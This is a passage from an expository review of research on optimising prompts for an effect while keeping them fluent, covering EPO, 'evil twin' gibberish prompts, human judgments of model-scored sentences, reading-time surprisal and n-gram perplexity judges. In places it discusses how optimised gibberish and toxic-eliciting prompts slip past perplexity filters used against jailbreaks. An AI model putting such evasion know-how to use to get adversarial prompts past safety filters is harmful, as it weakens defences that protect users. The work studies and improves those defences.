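Graham and colleagues tested EPO on features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the language model Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. They compared EPO with GPT-4o, which received a description of each feature and examples of text that activated it. Within the band of 3 to 9 nats, EPO's prompts produced stronger activations than GPT-4o's for 97% of the features and stronger activations than the best dataset examples for about 95%. GPT-4o's texts were fluent, but on average they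 reached only 0.45 times the highest activation in the dataset, compared with 3.11 times for EPO.

They also ran the search with one prompt at a time and no fluency penalty. Only 124 of its 306 outputs were within the band, compared with 754 of EPO's 838. The average activation over all outputs was also lower without the penalty, at 2.18 compared with 3.33. But EPO also used eight prompts, which makes it less likely to get stuck, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

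The trade-off between effect and fluency also depends on the quality of the search. Graham and colleagues built a version of EPO that uses a diffusion language model to rewrite part of the text every 15 rounds. It keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus a random selection of the others, and the model rewrites the rest. This changes several tokens together, which plain EPO can't do. Within the band, the modified version beat plain EPO on 60% of features and lost on 37%. Its average activation was 3.79, compared with 3.11 for plain EPO, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the improvement is probably real but modest.

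In another version, a language model suggests rewrites of the candidates every 50 rounds. When the task was to rewrite a sentence in a story, replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini reduced the average cross-entropy from 8.46 to 5.38 nats and the average effect from 2.18 to 1.71. The version with the smaller model still won 60% of comparisons within the band, because more of its outputs fell inside it. With a higher upper limit, the version with GPT-4o might have won instead.

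Cardoso and colleagues also used features from Gemma 2 2B, but in their tests EPO beat the unpenalised search on only 37% of 486 features. The two results are less contradictory than they look because the tests differed. Cardoso and colleagues gave the unpenalised search six separate starting prompts and compared activations without a limit on fluency, while Graham and colleagues gave it one at a time and counted only outputs within their fluency band.

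Cardoso and colleagues then tested the penalty more directly by adding it to the same search with weights from 0.3 to 9. Larger weights led to weaker activations on 50 features, which were chosen with a bias towards difficult ones. This counts against the idea that a fluency penalty helps a search avoid dead ends, at least when the penalty applies from the first round.

The penalty did not make the prompts easier to interpret either. Three raters, one of them an author, saw explanations of 60 features with examples from the dataset, then rated on a five-point scale how clearly the prompt for each feature showed the same pattern. A penalty with a weight of 1 made no significant difference to the ratings. Without a penalty, activation strength was positively correlated with ratings (0.645). ADAPT, the program that Cardoso and colleagues designed, got significantly better ratings, but it also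 differs from the plain search in how it chooses its starting prompts and makes changes, so its delayed penalty may not explain the improvement.

The raters were not judging naturalness, so a jumble of tokens that included the right word could get a high rating, especially from a rater who already had the explanation. Such text may be good enough for finding out what a feature responds to, and one of the usual reasons for wanting fluent text no longer applies.

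Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found a drawback in a different task. They took 100 ordinary instructions, had the language model Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to each, and searched for another prompt that would make those responses as probable as possible. The search often produced gibberish that matched the original instruction better than a natural paraphrase did, as measured by the divergence between the responses to the original and to its replacement.

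Adding a fluency penalty gave prompts with fewer strange tokens but a worse match to the original. The version without the penalty was closer on 70% of the instructions. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the penalised search returned a string ending "when atomic weapons född used", which includes the Swedish word for "born". This prompt was a better match than the unpenalised one, with a divergence of 0.7 against 4.4, but the two searches had started from different GPT-4 suggestions, and the penalised one had a much better start. Such differences add noise to each comparison but should roughly even out over 100 instructions.

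Melamed and colleagues call the trade-off "perhaps surprising", with good reason. The original instruction is itself a natural prompt with zero divergence, so the measured trade-off must come largely from the search, which failed to find that prompt with or without the penalty. A steep trade-off is therefore weak evidence that fluent text with the wanted effect does not exist.

They also restricted the vocabulary by removing about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, all absent from a collection of English text. This got rid of the special characters without a clear change in the match, but it did not produce sentences. For "Give 5 examples of common family values", the search returned "great values some proved For family Family importance".

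## Sentences that language models accept and people reject

Researchers who search for fluent text usually have another purpose, and few of them ask people how natural the results are. Cardoso and colleagues, for example, asked raters how clearly a prompt showed a pattern. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, made readers' judgments their main measure. They altered sentences without letting their probability under a language model fall below its starting value, then asked people to choose between the resulting sentences. This is the most direct test so far of how well a language model judges fluency when text is optimised against it.

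### Nine models and 100 readers

Golan and colleagues tested nine language models. Two were n-gram models, one for two-word sequences and the other for three-word sequences. Two were recurrent networks, a simple RNN and a more complex LSTM, which read a text word by word and carry a summary of it forward. The other five were transformers, the design behind most current language models: BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and the largest version of GPT-2. All of these except GPT-2 predict a token from the words on both sides of it. To get a probability for a whole sentence from those four, the researchers blanked out every word, restored the words in a random order while adding up their log-probabilities, and averaged the totals over 100 orders.

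All the sentences had eight words. 100 native English speakers in the United States saw two sentences at a time, chose the one they would be more likely to come across in speech or writing, and indicated one of three levels of confidence. A forced choice avoids a problem with rating scales, where a person's score for one sentence depends on the sentences they have just read.

The participants worked in ten groups of ten, and each group saw its own set of 165 pairs. In twelve of these pairs, one sentence was a scrambled copy of the other. Golan and colleagues replaced 21 people who got more than one of the twelve wrong.

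People disagree about some pairs, so no model could predict every choice. To estimate how well an ideal model could do, the researchers predicted each participant's choices from the majority vote of the other nine people in the group. The accuracy of these predictions is a lower bound on the noise ceiling. If a model scores significantly below it, people agree about something that the model's probabilities do not reflect.

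### How the search altered a sentence

The search started from a natural sentence *n* and used two models. It looked for a sentence *s* that was as improbable as possible under one model, *R*, but at least as probable as the original under the other, *A*:

$$s^*=\arg\min_{s}\ \log p_R(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p_A(s)\ge \log p_A(n)$$

The program picked one of the eight positions and searched a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that lowered *R*'s probability most without breaking the condition on *A*. It then moved to another position, and stopped after eight failed attempts in a row.

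One search began with "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". With ELECTRA as *A* and GPT-2 as *R*, it ended with "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". With the roles reversed, it ended with "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

Model *A* judged fluency, with the original sentence setting the threshold at the level of real text. The search looked for sentences with a low probability under *R*. Every sentence stayed eight words long, and only 42 determiners and prepositions, such as "the" and "with", could occur twice, so the search could not exploit length or repeat content words. Raising the probability under *A* above the threshold gained nothing, so any failures are separate from the likelihood trap.

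For each of the 36 pairs of models, the program produced 100 sets of three sentences, each containing an original and two altered versions, one for each assignment of the roles. From each pair's 100 sets, Golan and colleagues kept the ten with the strongest disagreement between the models, while ensuring that the originals ranged from probable to improbable. The results therefore describe the search's more successful attempts, not its average output.

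### An antelope and a rattle

GPT-2 did worst on pairs like this one, in which both sentences are altered:

| Sentence | Log-probability, GPT-2 | Log-probability, RoBERTa | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can reach his stories on an instant. | −64.92 | −59.98 | 10 |
| Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope. | −40.45 | −90.87 | 0 |

GPT-2 assigns the antelope sentence a log-probability 24.47 higher than the other sentence's. If these are natural logarithms, the antelope sentence is about 42 billion times as probable. RoBERTa's figures differ by 30.89 in the opposite direction, a factor of about 26 trillion.

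"You can reach his stories on an instant" is also odd, but GPT-2 makes the same error when the alternative is a real sentence. It gave "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", which comes from Reddit, a log-probability of −50.72, making the antelope sentence about 29,000 times as probable. A filter based on GPT-2's sentence probabilities would therefore accept the antelope sentence if it accepted the rust sentence.

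Golan and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, whereas perplexity averages over tokens. Switching to perplexity would not have improved GPT-2's results much. In 37 of 40 pairs of altered sentences that set GPT-2 against another transformer, the sentence with the higher probability under GPT-2 had at least as many tokens as the other, so it also had the lower perplexity.

It is unclear why GPT-2 gives the antelope sentence such a high probability. In a later analysis of the altered pairs, Golan and colleagues found that the words in the sentences GPT-2 rated more probable were less related to each other in meaning than the words in the sentences people chose. "Behead", "rattles" and "antelope" fit this pattern, but the pattern doesn't explain the score.

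### From random pairs to altered sentences

The first comparison used 90 random pairs of Reddit sentences. All nine models predicted people's choices better than chance, and none was significantly below the noise ceiling. The models did not differ significantly from one another, even though they ranged from a table of two-word counts to GPT-2.

Differences between the models appeared once the researchers chose sentence pairs on which the models disagreed. A program selected these pairs from 231,725 Reddit sentences so that each model gave an above-median probability to a different sentence. All the models except GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA were significantly below the noise ceiling on these pairs. When both sentences were altered, all except GPT-2 were significantly below it, and the simple recurrent network and the n-gram models fell far below 50%.

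Scores below 50% are less alarming here than they look. The two models in a controversial pair always favour different sentences, so a person's choice agrees with one model and disagrees with the other. The average over all nine models must therefore be exactly 50%, and if some models score above that, others must score below it. These pairs can be used to rank the models, but not to show that all of them fail.

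The third comparison set an altered sentence against its own original. Model *A* rated the altered sentence at least as probable as the original, so if its probabilities matched human judgment, people should have chosen the altered sentence at least half the time. They chose it less than half the time for all nine models, and every model scored significantly below the noise ceiling. Each model was tested as *A* on 80 such pairs, for 800 individual choices per model.

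In these examples, all ten participants chose the original:

| Model *A* | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | I always cover for him and make excuses. (−36.46) | We either wish for it or ourselves do. (−36.15) |
| ELECTRA | One of the ones I did required it. (−35.97) | Many of the years I did done so. (−35.77) |
| BERT | There were no guns in the Bronze Age. (−48.48) | There is rich finds from the Bronze Age. (−48.46) |
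| RoBERTa | This is why I will never understand boys. (−46.88) | This is why I will never kiss boys. (−46.75) |

The log-probabilities in each row are nearly equal, as is usual with a threshold. GPT-2 assigns its altered sentence only about 1.4 times the probability of the original, which is closer to a tie than to a preference. A tie would predict an even split among readers, but they voted ten to none.

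Even when the search minimised the probability from only a table of word counts, it found sentences that GPT-2 accepted and most people rejected. With GPT-2 as *A* and this two-word model as *R*, people chose the altered sentence in only 22 of 100 cases. (The paper calls these 100 sentence pairs, but its design implies ten pairs with ten readers each.)

The models' low probabilities were more reliable than their high ones. When the search had lowered a model's probability for a sentence, people usually agreed that the sentence had become less likely, and no model was significantly below the noise ceiling on these pairs. This is an easier test, since most changes to a natural sentence make it worse, but it suggests that after a search, a low fluency score is better evidence that a text is unnatural than a high score is that it is natural.

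Participants occasionally chose the altered sentence over the original. For example, a search with ELECTRA as *A* and the simple recurrent network as *R* changed "Sit at the front and break your neck" to "Stand near the cafe and sip your coffee", and all ten participants chose the sentence about coffee.

### Why correlation with human judgment hid the problem

On random pairs, two models gave the higher probability to the same sentence 84.5% of the time on average. GPT-2 and RoBERTa agreed on 93.3%, or all but six of the 90 pairs. Two models can differ in accuracy only on pairs where they disagree, so even if people had sided with GPT-2 on all six, its accuracy would have been less than seven percentage points higher than RoBERTa's.

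Natural sentences also don't show why a model's score is high. Common words, ordinary grammar and familiar subjects tend to occur together in human writing, so a model can predict human choices by responding to any of them. Golan and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings. An earlier study reported that GPT-2's internal activity explained about 100% of the explainable variance in people's brain responses to natural sentences. Yet GPT-2 gives a higher probability to "We either wish for it or ourselves do" than to a sentence somebody wrote.

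Golan and colleagues demonstrated the problem most clearly with two ways of scoring sentences under the same model. A popular shortcut for BERT-like models is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which adds up the log-probability of each token given all the other tokens:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(s)=\sum_{i}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},w_{i+1},\dots,w_N)$$

On random natural sentences, this predicted human judgments at least as well as the researchers' slower method of averaging over 100 orders. Earlier studies had also found that it correlated with acceptability ratings. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports that in one such line of work, the two best models, BERT and XLNet, had correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 with human ratings.

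Golan and colleagues then searched for sentences on which the two scores disagreed, and showed 120 pairs to 30 new participants. In one pair, BERT's pseudo-log-likelihood was −55.14 for "I found so many in things and called" and −22.84 for "Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone". All 30 people chose the first sentence. The slower method also ranked the first sentence higher, giving the second a score of −162.31.

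BERT scores these sentences well because of their long words. It splits a word such as "methamphetamine" into several tokens, and each token is easy to predict from the rest of the word, so a list of long, unrelated words gets an excellent pseudo-log-likelihood. The flaw hardly affects correlations on natural text, because few natural eight-word sentences consist mainly of such words. But a search for high-scoring text will still find these words if they raise the score.

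### How far the result extends

An eight-word sentence can express a complete thought, but it is too short to contain a loop, a change of subject or an argument that reaches no conclusion. All the sentences were in English. The experiment doesn't show how a judge would score optimised paragraphs, though longer text has more places where a fault could go unnoticed.

The searches also favoured unnatural text more directly than most do, because they looked for sentences with a low probability under another language model, and such sentences are usually stranger. A search for text that activates a neuron doesn't particularly favour bad English, so people might reject a smaller share of its results at the same threshold. The experiment still shows that many unnatural sentences score above the threshold and that a simple word-by-word search can find them.

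Participants could reject a sentence for its grammar or for its subject, so their judgements of naturalness do not quite measure fluency. Their instructions said that "I should drink some water before we go" was more probable than a sentence about puppies riding on horses, because what it describes happens more often. Another example was about a grammatical error. All ten participants rejected "This is why I will never kiss boys", which is good English, presumably because people say it less often than the original.

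This wording favoured the models in one respect. Participants judged how probable a text was, which is what the models estimate, and the models still failed. But the share of choices that went against a model doesn't measure how much unnatural text it accepted, since some of the rejected sentences were only unusual. Asking people whether somebody might plausibly write each sentence would have separated the unnatural sentences from the unusual ones.

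Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the researchers, said in a news release from Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute that the models' computations lack something about how people process language. The experiment can't show what is missing or what would supply it, because the nine models differ in design, training text and training task all at once.

### Larger models and reading times

GPT-2 did best in the experiment overall, and the n-gram models and the simple recurrent network did worst, which suggests that better language models make better judges. Studies of reading seem to suggest the opposite. People spend longer on words with a high surprisal. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites findings that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages, and that in six English datasets the extra time rises in proportion to surprisal. Researchers who measure reading times also don't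 have to explain to participants what "likely" or "natural" means.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that the better a model was at predicting text, the worse its surprisal matched reading times. Early studies had found the opposite. Oh and Schuler tested 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT) with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. They used two sets of reading times, one from 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time and one from eye-tracking of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

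For each model, Oh and Schuler measured how much surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading time that already included factors such as word length and position. Within each family, the improvement shrank with every step up in model size on both datasets. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset.

The larger models assigned too little surprisal to nouns and adjectives, especially names. Readers slowed down at these words even though the models predicted them easily. Oh and Schuler attribute this to the models' vast training text, from which they learn sequences and facts that most readers don't know. A later paper, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), found that most models of current sizes matched reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and that the match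 worsened with further training. GPT-2's training text was an estimated 15 billion tokens.

One of Golan and colleagues' natural pairs may illustrate the same problem. GPT-2 assigned "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a log-probability of −32.26, far above the −50.72 for the sentence about rust, but all ten participants chose the rust sentence. Vernon Roche is a video game character whose name probably appeared often enough in GPT-2's training data for the model to complete it, while the participants may never have heard of him. Text that is predictable to a judge model can be hard for readers to follow if the model's training covered much more than they know.

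*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) tested whether the effect arises because larger models saw the test passages during training. The effect remained in models trained on text filtered to exclude those passages. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) lists this effect, along with large models' unusually accurate predictions of rare words, among the reasons to question large models as stand-ins for human readers. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues that reading times follow simpler statistics. It cites evidence that adding one-word and two-word frequencies to a model's surprisal improves reading-time predictions more when the model is better at predicting text.

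The main reply is that large models' earlier layers can predict reading time better than their final output does. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can extract a next-word prediction from any of them. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) summarises this work, including *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025). Early layers best predicted how long people looked at a word, while deeper layers did better on slower measures, such as a brain response to unexpected words and a task in which readers pick the next word from two options. This doesn't help a judge based on ordinary perplexity, because ordinary perplexity uses only the final layer.

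The two lines of research may disagree partly because they measure different behaviour. The time spent looking at a word reflects a quick reaction to it, whereas Golan and colleagues' participants could read both sentences in full and think about them. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) also found that different statistics match different kinds of human behaviour. Among the Pythia models, the smallest followed five-word frequencies most closely, with a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.44 for one about forty times its size. But when people filled in the next word, their answers were only weakly related to those frequencies.

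A good fit to reading times is therefore no reason to use a small or n-gram model to judge fluency. Oh and Schuler's data come from natural stories and editorials, so the fit is an average that excludes the unnatural text a search might find. In Golan and colleagues' experiment, the bigram model gave "One versed in circumference of highschool I rambled" a higher probability than "A buyer can own a genuine product also", but all ten participants ranked them the other way round.

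### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Golan and colleagues' experiment with current large models. The closest later tests use sentences that researchers wrote themselves, and their conclusions differ. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) re-examined 80 sentences from an earlier study, which had asked models in words about the sentences and found that they couldn't tell good grammar from bad. The new paper instead compared the probabilities of matched sentences and found good agreement with human judgments. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compared 50 ordinary sentences with rarer, odd and ungrammatical ones, and reached the conclusion in its title.

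The difference is probably partly due to how closely the sentences match, since probability is a better guide to grammar when the message stays the same. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-2 gives the worse of two sentences 146 trillion times the probability of the better one. Hu and colleagues found that the probabilities of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one were less closely related when their meanings were further apart. A word-by-word search starts with a minimal difference between the sentences, which grows with each replacement. One search turned "I always cover for him and make excuses" into "We either wish for it or ourselves do", which has almost nothing in common with the original.

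A current model would probably give the antelope sentence a low probability, but that would be weak evidence of progress, because the search chose that sentence for a weakness in GPT-2. A fair test of a newer model would need a new search against that model. The results would be easier to interpret if the model had not been trained for conversation. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of grammatical judgments on common and rare words, found that this training can make it easier to get such judgments by asking a model directly, but harder to interpret raw probabilities. A chat model may give a bare sentence a low probability because the sentence doesn't look like part of a dialogue.

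## When the judge and the target model differ, and when they are the same

In Golan and colleagues' experiment, a sentence only had to score well with language models and human readers. Most searches for fluent text also involve a target model. Researchers can use the target as its own judge or add a separate one. If the target is also the judge, a single flaw in it can increase both the text's effect and its fluency score. A separate judge makes this less likely, but it may split the text into tokens differently, encode different knowledge, or score the text in a different setting from the target's.

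### One model as judge and target

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, started from answers such as "Roger Federer" and searched for questions that would lead a model to give them. They used a small version of Llama 3.2 as both judge and target, after training it further on questions that people had typed into a search engine. The score for a question *q* with the answer *a* is

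$$\log P(a\mid q)+\log P(q)=\log P(q,a)$$

The first term measures how strongly the question leads to the answer, and the second measures the question's fluency. Their sum is the log-probability of the question and answer as one text. The highest-scoring question therefore begins the text to which the model assigns the highest probability among those that end in the answer.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues drew questions at random, favouring probable ones, rather than searching for the most probable question, because the most probable text is often degenerate. They started from a question that another model had guessed from the answer. Under the shared model, their questions were closer in probability to real questions than those from the three comparison methods.

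Some of the questions were still odd. One for "Roger Federer" was "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". Another, about the two sides in the First World War, was "was the and fought in ww1 together too?" The tennis question is less strange as a search query, since people add "wikipedia" to their searches. The real question in the dataset, "who has the maximum number of wimbledon singles title", isn't good English either. The judge had learned what search queries look like, and most readers expect a question to look different.

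The researchers also asked a separate language model to pick the most plausible of four questions, one from each method. The model chose their method's question for 329 of 371 answers. But the other methods had started from random tokens and returned mostly gibberish, the instructions named the methods, and none of the options was written by a person. The result shows that the sampled questions were better than gibberish, but not how close they came to human writing.

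With self-perplexity, a single quirk of the model's training data can also improve both terms. If the phrase "tennis wikipedia page" often appeared near Federer's name in that data, the phrase would be easy to predict and would also make "Roger Federer" a likely answer. A judge trained on other text might not score the phrase as well.

For example, suppose that 1,000 unnatural strings have the wanted effect. A separate judge that wrongly accepts 1% of unnatural strings, whatever their effect, lets 10 through. If the quirks that produce the effect also make 30% of the strings predictable to the target, self-perplexity lets 300 through.

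However, the two errors do not always occur together. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues searched without the fluency term, they found prompts that led to the answer more reliably than real questions did, but the same model gave those prompts a very low probability. Self-perplexity therefore excludes a great deal of gibberish, and the danger is limited to strings that are both effective and predictable.

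Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, also object that self-perplexity cannot be compared between target models. Suppose the prompts for one model have an average perplexity of 50 under that model, and the prompts for a second model have an average of 100 under the second. The second set of prompts may be stranger, or the second model may be worse at predicting text. Scoring both sets with the same separate judge would remove this ambiguity.

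### How a separate judge can differ from the target

Two judges can give the same sentence different perplexities because their tokenisers split it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose both assign a sentence a total surprisal of 40 nats, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 16. The averages per token are 4 and 2.5 nats, so the perplexities are about 55 and 12, even though both judges assign the sentence the same probability. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both the same score.

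Tokenisers can also change the tokens that the target receives. A search might choose "un" and "able" as separate tokens and measure their effect. When somebody copies the result as plain text, a tokeniser may turn "unable" into a single token, which may have a different effect. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used two models with different tokenisers in one search, so they converted each candidate back into plain text before the models scored it.

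Some of the gibberish in optimised prompts also comes from tokenisers, which split words into fragments that a search can combine in any order. To avoid this, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, trained a small model on children's stories with a tokeniser that used only whole words. They then searched for a prompt with the same effect as "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." The result contained no fragments but was no closer to a sentence. It begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat".

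Differences in training data matter even when the tokenisers match. A judge trained on newspapers would give a line of computer code a high perplexity, even if the line looks normal to a programmer and a target trained on code gives it a low one. Conversely, a judge trained on a lot of text about a subject would give a low perplexity to a passage that seems strange to a reader who has never heard of the subject.

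When the target is a chat model, its input format may also differ from the judge's. The chat model receives a user's message between markers that show who is speaking, often after instructions from the developer, whereas a judge may score the message alone. "Write me a limerick about income tax" is an ordinary request to a chatbot, but a judge given only that sentence may score it as the first line of a web page, where it would be unlikely.

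The surrounding conversation can also change how natural a text is. "The blue one, in a medium" is a good answer to a shop assistant's question but is hard to predict by itself. "She ordered the soup" is fluent alone but out of place in the middle of instructions for a tax return. A judge that scores only the optimised text will miss this mismatch, but the reader, who sees the whole document, will notice it.

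Finally, the judge may be less capable than the target or the reader. In "The key to the old wooden cabinets are missing", a judge that scores each word using only the word before it would miss the error, because "cabinets are" is a common pair. To detect the error, it would have to connect "are" with "key". A weak judge may also score a correct mathematical proof as almost as unpredictable as a random series of formulas, even though a stronger target can follow the proof.

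### GPT-3 as an outside judge

In a small test, Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 or GPT-J, a model about eight times larger, produce particular two-token toxic comments, with no fluency term in the search. They then computed the average log-perplexity under GPT-3 of 100 prompts of each length from two to eight tokens.

The prompts found on GPT-J had lower log-perplexity at every length, by 0.6 to 5.0 points and by 1.8 on average. If these are natural logarithms, a difference of 1.8 points means perplexity was about one-sixth as high.

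Because the search never used GPT-3's score, it could not have exploited GPT-3's weaknesses. This makes the result better evidence than a low score from a judge that guided the search. It suggests that prompts which work on a better language model tend to be more predictable to other models too, even when the search doesn't optimise for fluency.

But the experiment can't isolate the effect of capability, because it uses only two target models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, which also differ in their training text. GPT-J may have more in common with GPT-3. The searches may also have succeeded on different toxic comments for each model, and some comments may be easier to elicit with natural prompts.

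The researchers found the GPT-J prompts more natural when they read them, but they didn't report ratings from independent readers. Their randomly chosen examples include "spew pointlessellectual" for GPT-2 and "it utterly computer" for GPT-J. The second consists of whole words, but a reader would be unlikely to find either natural. A lower score under GPT-3 therefore shows an improvement over GPT-2's prompts, but the prompts can still be unnatural.

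### Evil twins

Models often respond to prompts that people find meaningless. Melamed and colleagues found gibberish prompts, which they call "evil twins", that can replace ordinary instructions to Vicuna-7B. The table compares two of them with GPT-4's attempts to guess the original instruction from Vicuna's responses. The number in brackets is the divergence, and a lower value means the prompt's effect is closer to the original's.

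| Original instruction | GPT-4's guess | Evil twin |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? (16.3) | begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "of stars efect" (4.4) |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? (19.4) | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno (3.7) |

A divergence of 4.4, in natural logarithms, means a typical response is about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original. For GPT-4's question about stars, a typical response is about 12 million times less probable.

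The comparison favours the twins because the search minimised this divergence, while GPT-4 made a single guess. That guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", also changed the task slightly by leaving out the request for two ways.

The twins also work on models that played no part in the search. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of them to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself, and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original instruction. Vicuna-7B got the top rating for 71 prompts, Gemini Pro for 75 and GPT-4 for 62. Claude 3 Haiku was the only model to get it for fewer than half, with 36. So a second model responding well to a strange prompt is not good evidence that people will understand it.

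We don't know how much of the twin prompts people would understand, because Melamed and colleagues didn't ask anyone to answer them. Someone who read "aerate soil" could probably guess what the prompt was about, though not that it asked for exactly two methods. A judge of fluency should reject such a prompt even if people can understand part of it, since they may still find it unnatural.

In the Pythia family, prompts found on larger models transferred well to smaller ones, but transfer from smaller to larger models was weaker. A more capable model may therefore lack some of the quirks that a search finds in a weaker one.

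### What the strange tokens do

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined 208 ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B produce a chosen continuation. They removed tokens one at a time, as long as the model's output stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Many of the removed tokens were digits, punctuation or pieces of code. The search had to fill ten positions, so some tokens were probably just filler.

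Useless tokens can strongly affect the fluency score. Suppose eight tokens have a surprisal of 3 nats each and two useless ones have 12 each. The average is 4.8 nats, a perplexity of about 120. If the useless tokens could be removed without making the others harder to predict, the perplexity would fall to about 20. Part of the apparent conflict between effect and fluency may therefore come from keeping the text at a fixed length.

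The last token of a prompt was rarely removable, and it often led naturally into the continuation. Most adjacent token pairs inside the prompts never occurred in the Pile, Pythia's training data. But the pairs formed by a prompt's last token and its continuation's first token were about as common as pairs in natural text. A judge that scored only the join between an optimised prompt and its continuation would detect few problems.

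Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Some had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, while others had only a few with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The tokens that had looked important to the four researchers had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so the prompts were not completely opaque to people who could also see the output.

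Earlier, Melamed and colleagues had found that the twins were generally more sensitive to changes than ordinary prompts were. They replaced each token with a special "unknown" symbol instead of trying thousands of alternatives. The two results are compatible because a token can be important and still have a few good substitutes.

Models also depend on only some of the tokens in natural text. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove an average of 61% of the tokens from natural prompts without changing the continuation. Some of the shortened prompts read like telegrams. This supports the view that strange prompts exploit the way models normally process language. However, they checked only the model's top continuation, and removing the tokens may still have changed the probabilities of others.

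Other evidence points to differences inside the models. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) concludes that language models have developed a distinct pathway for machine-generated prompts. In the 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers that distinguished optimised from natural prompts with high accuracy, using only a small part of a model's internal activity. But in most layers, switching off the most distinctive features affected the model's predictions about equally for both kinds of prompt, so optimised prompts may not depend on a separate pathway.

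The optimised prompts also contained more rare tokens and used their vocabulary more evenly than natural ones. For Pythia-1.4B, the entropy of the token frequencies was 93% of its maximum for optimised prompts and 80% for the originals. Even a simple frequency count would therefore help identify this kind of gibberish, but it would be less useful against a search that avoided rare tokens because of a fluency penalty.

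### Unnatural languages

Duan and colleagues looked for strings, which they call unnatural languages, that models could translate back into ordinary sentences. A sentence about a girl who collected starfish became a string that begins "lEach and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly". The researchers searched with Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, then tested whether five other models could answer plain-English questions about the strings.

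One set of questions was about invented facts, so the models could not answer from memory. Another contained 100 easy mathematics problems. As a baseline, Duan and colleagues shuffled the words of the original text and added special characters.

| Share of correct answers, average of five models | Original text | Shuffled text | Unnatural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
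| Mathematics problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The models answered more than half of the factual questions even when the words were shuffled, so part of their success with unnatural text probably comes from recognising names and numbers. But their accuracy on the mathematics problems was twice as high with unnatural text as with shuffled text. The search had apparently preserved some information about how the words and numbers were related.

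Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replacing the instructions with unnatural versions. These models won between 47% and 52% of comparisons with models trained on the ordinary instructions. The answers were still in plain English, and a model can learn a lot from answers alone, so this result doesn't by itself show that the models learned from the unnatural text. On one common-sense test, Llama 3 8B scored 60% after training with empty instructions, 58% with unnatural ones and 53% with natural ones. The two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 70B, scored higher on that test with unnatural instructions than with empty or random ones.

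The title of Duan and colleagues' paper calls unnatural languages "features" of language models. That may be right for a researcher who wants to convey information to a model, but it doesn't make the strings any better for a human reader. Because the target can answer correctly from strings that read badly to people, its correct answers are no substitute for a fluency score.

### A judge made of word-pair counts

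Neural judges and neural targets may share weaknesses because they have similar designs and training data. Boreiko and colleagues built a simpler judge by counting pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and other text. Its purpose was to compare attacks on safety-trained models by a common standard, but it can score any text. If *C*(*ab*) is the number of times token *b* follows token *a*, and *V* is the number of different tokens, the probability of *b* after *a* is

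$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{C(ab)+1}{C(a)+V}$$

Adding one to every count keeps the probability of an unseen pair above zero. Suppose there are 32,000 different tokens and *a* occurs a million times. A token that follows *a* 50,000 times then has a surprisal of 3.0 nats, and one that never follows it has a surprisal of 13.8 nats.

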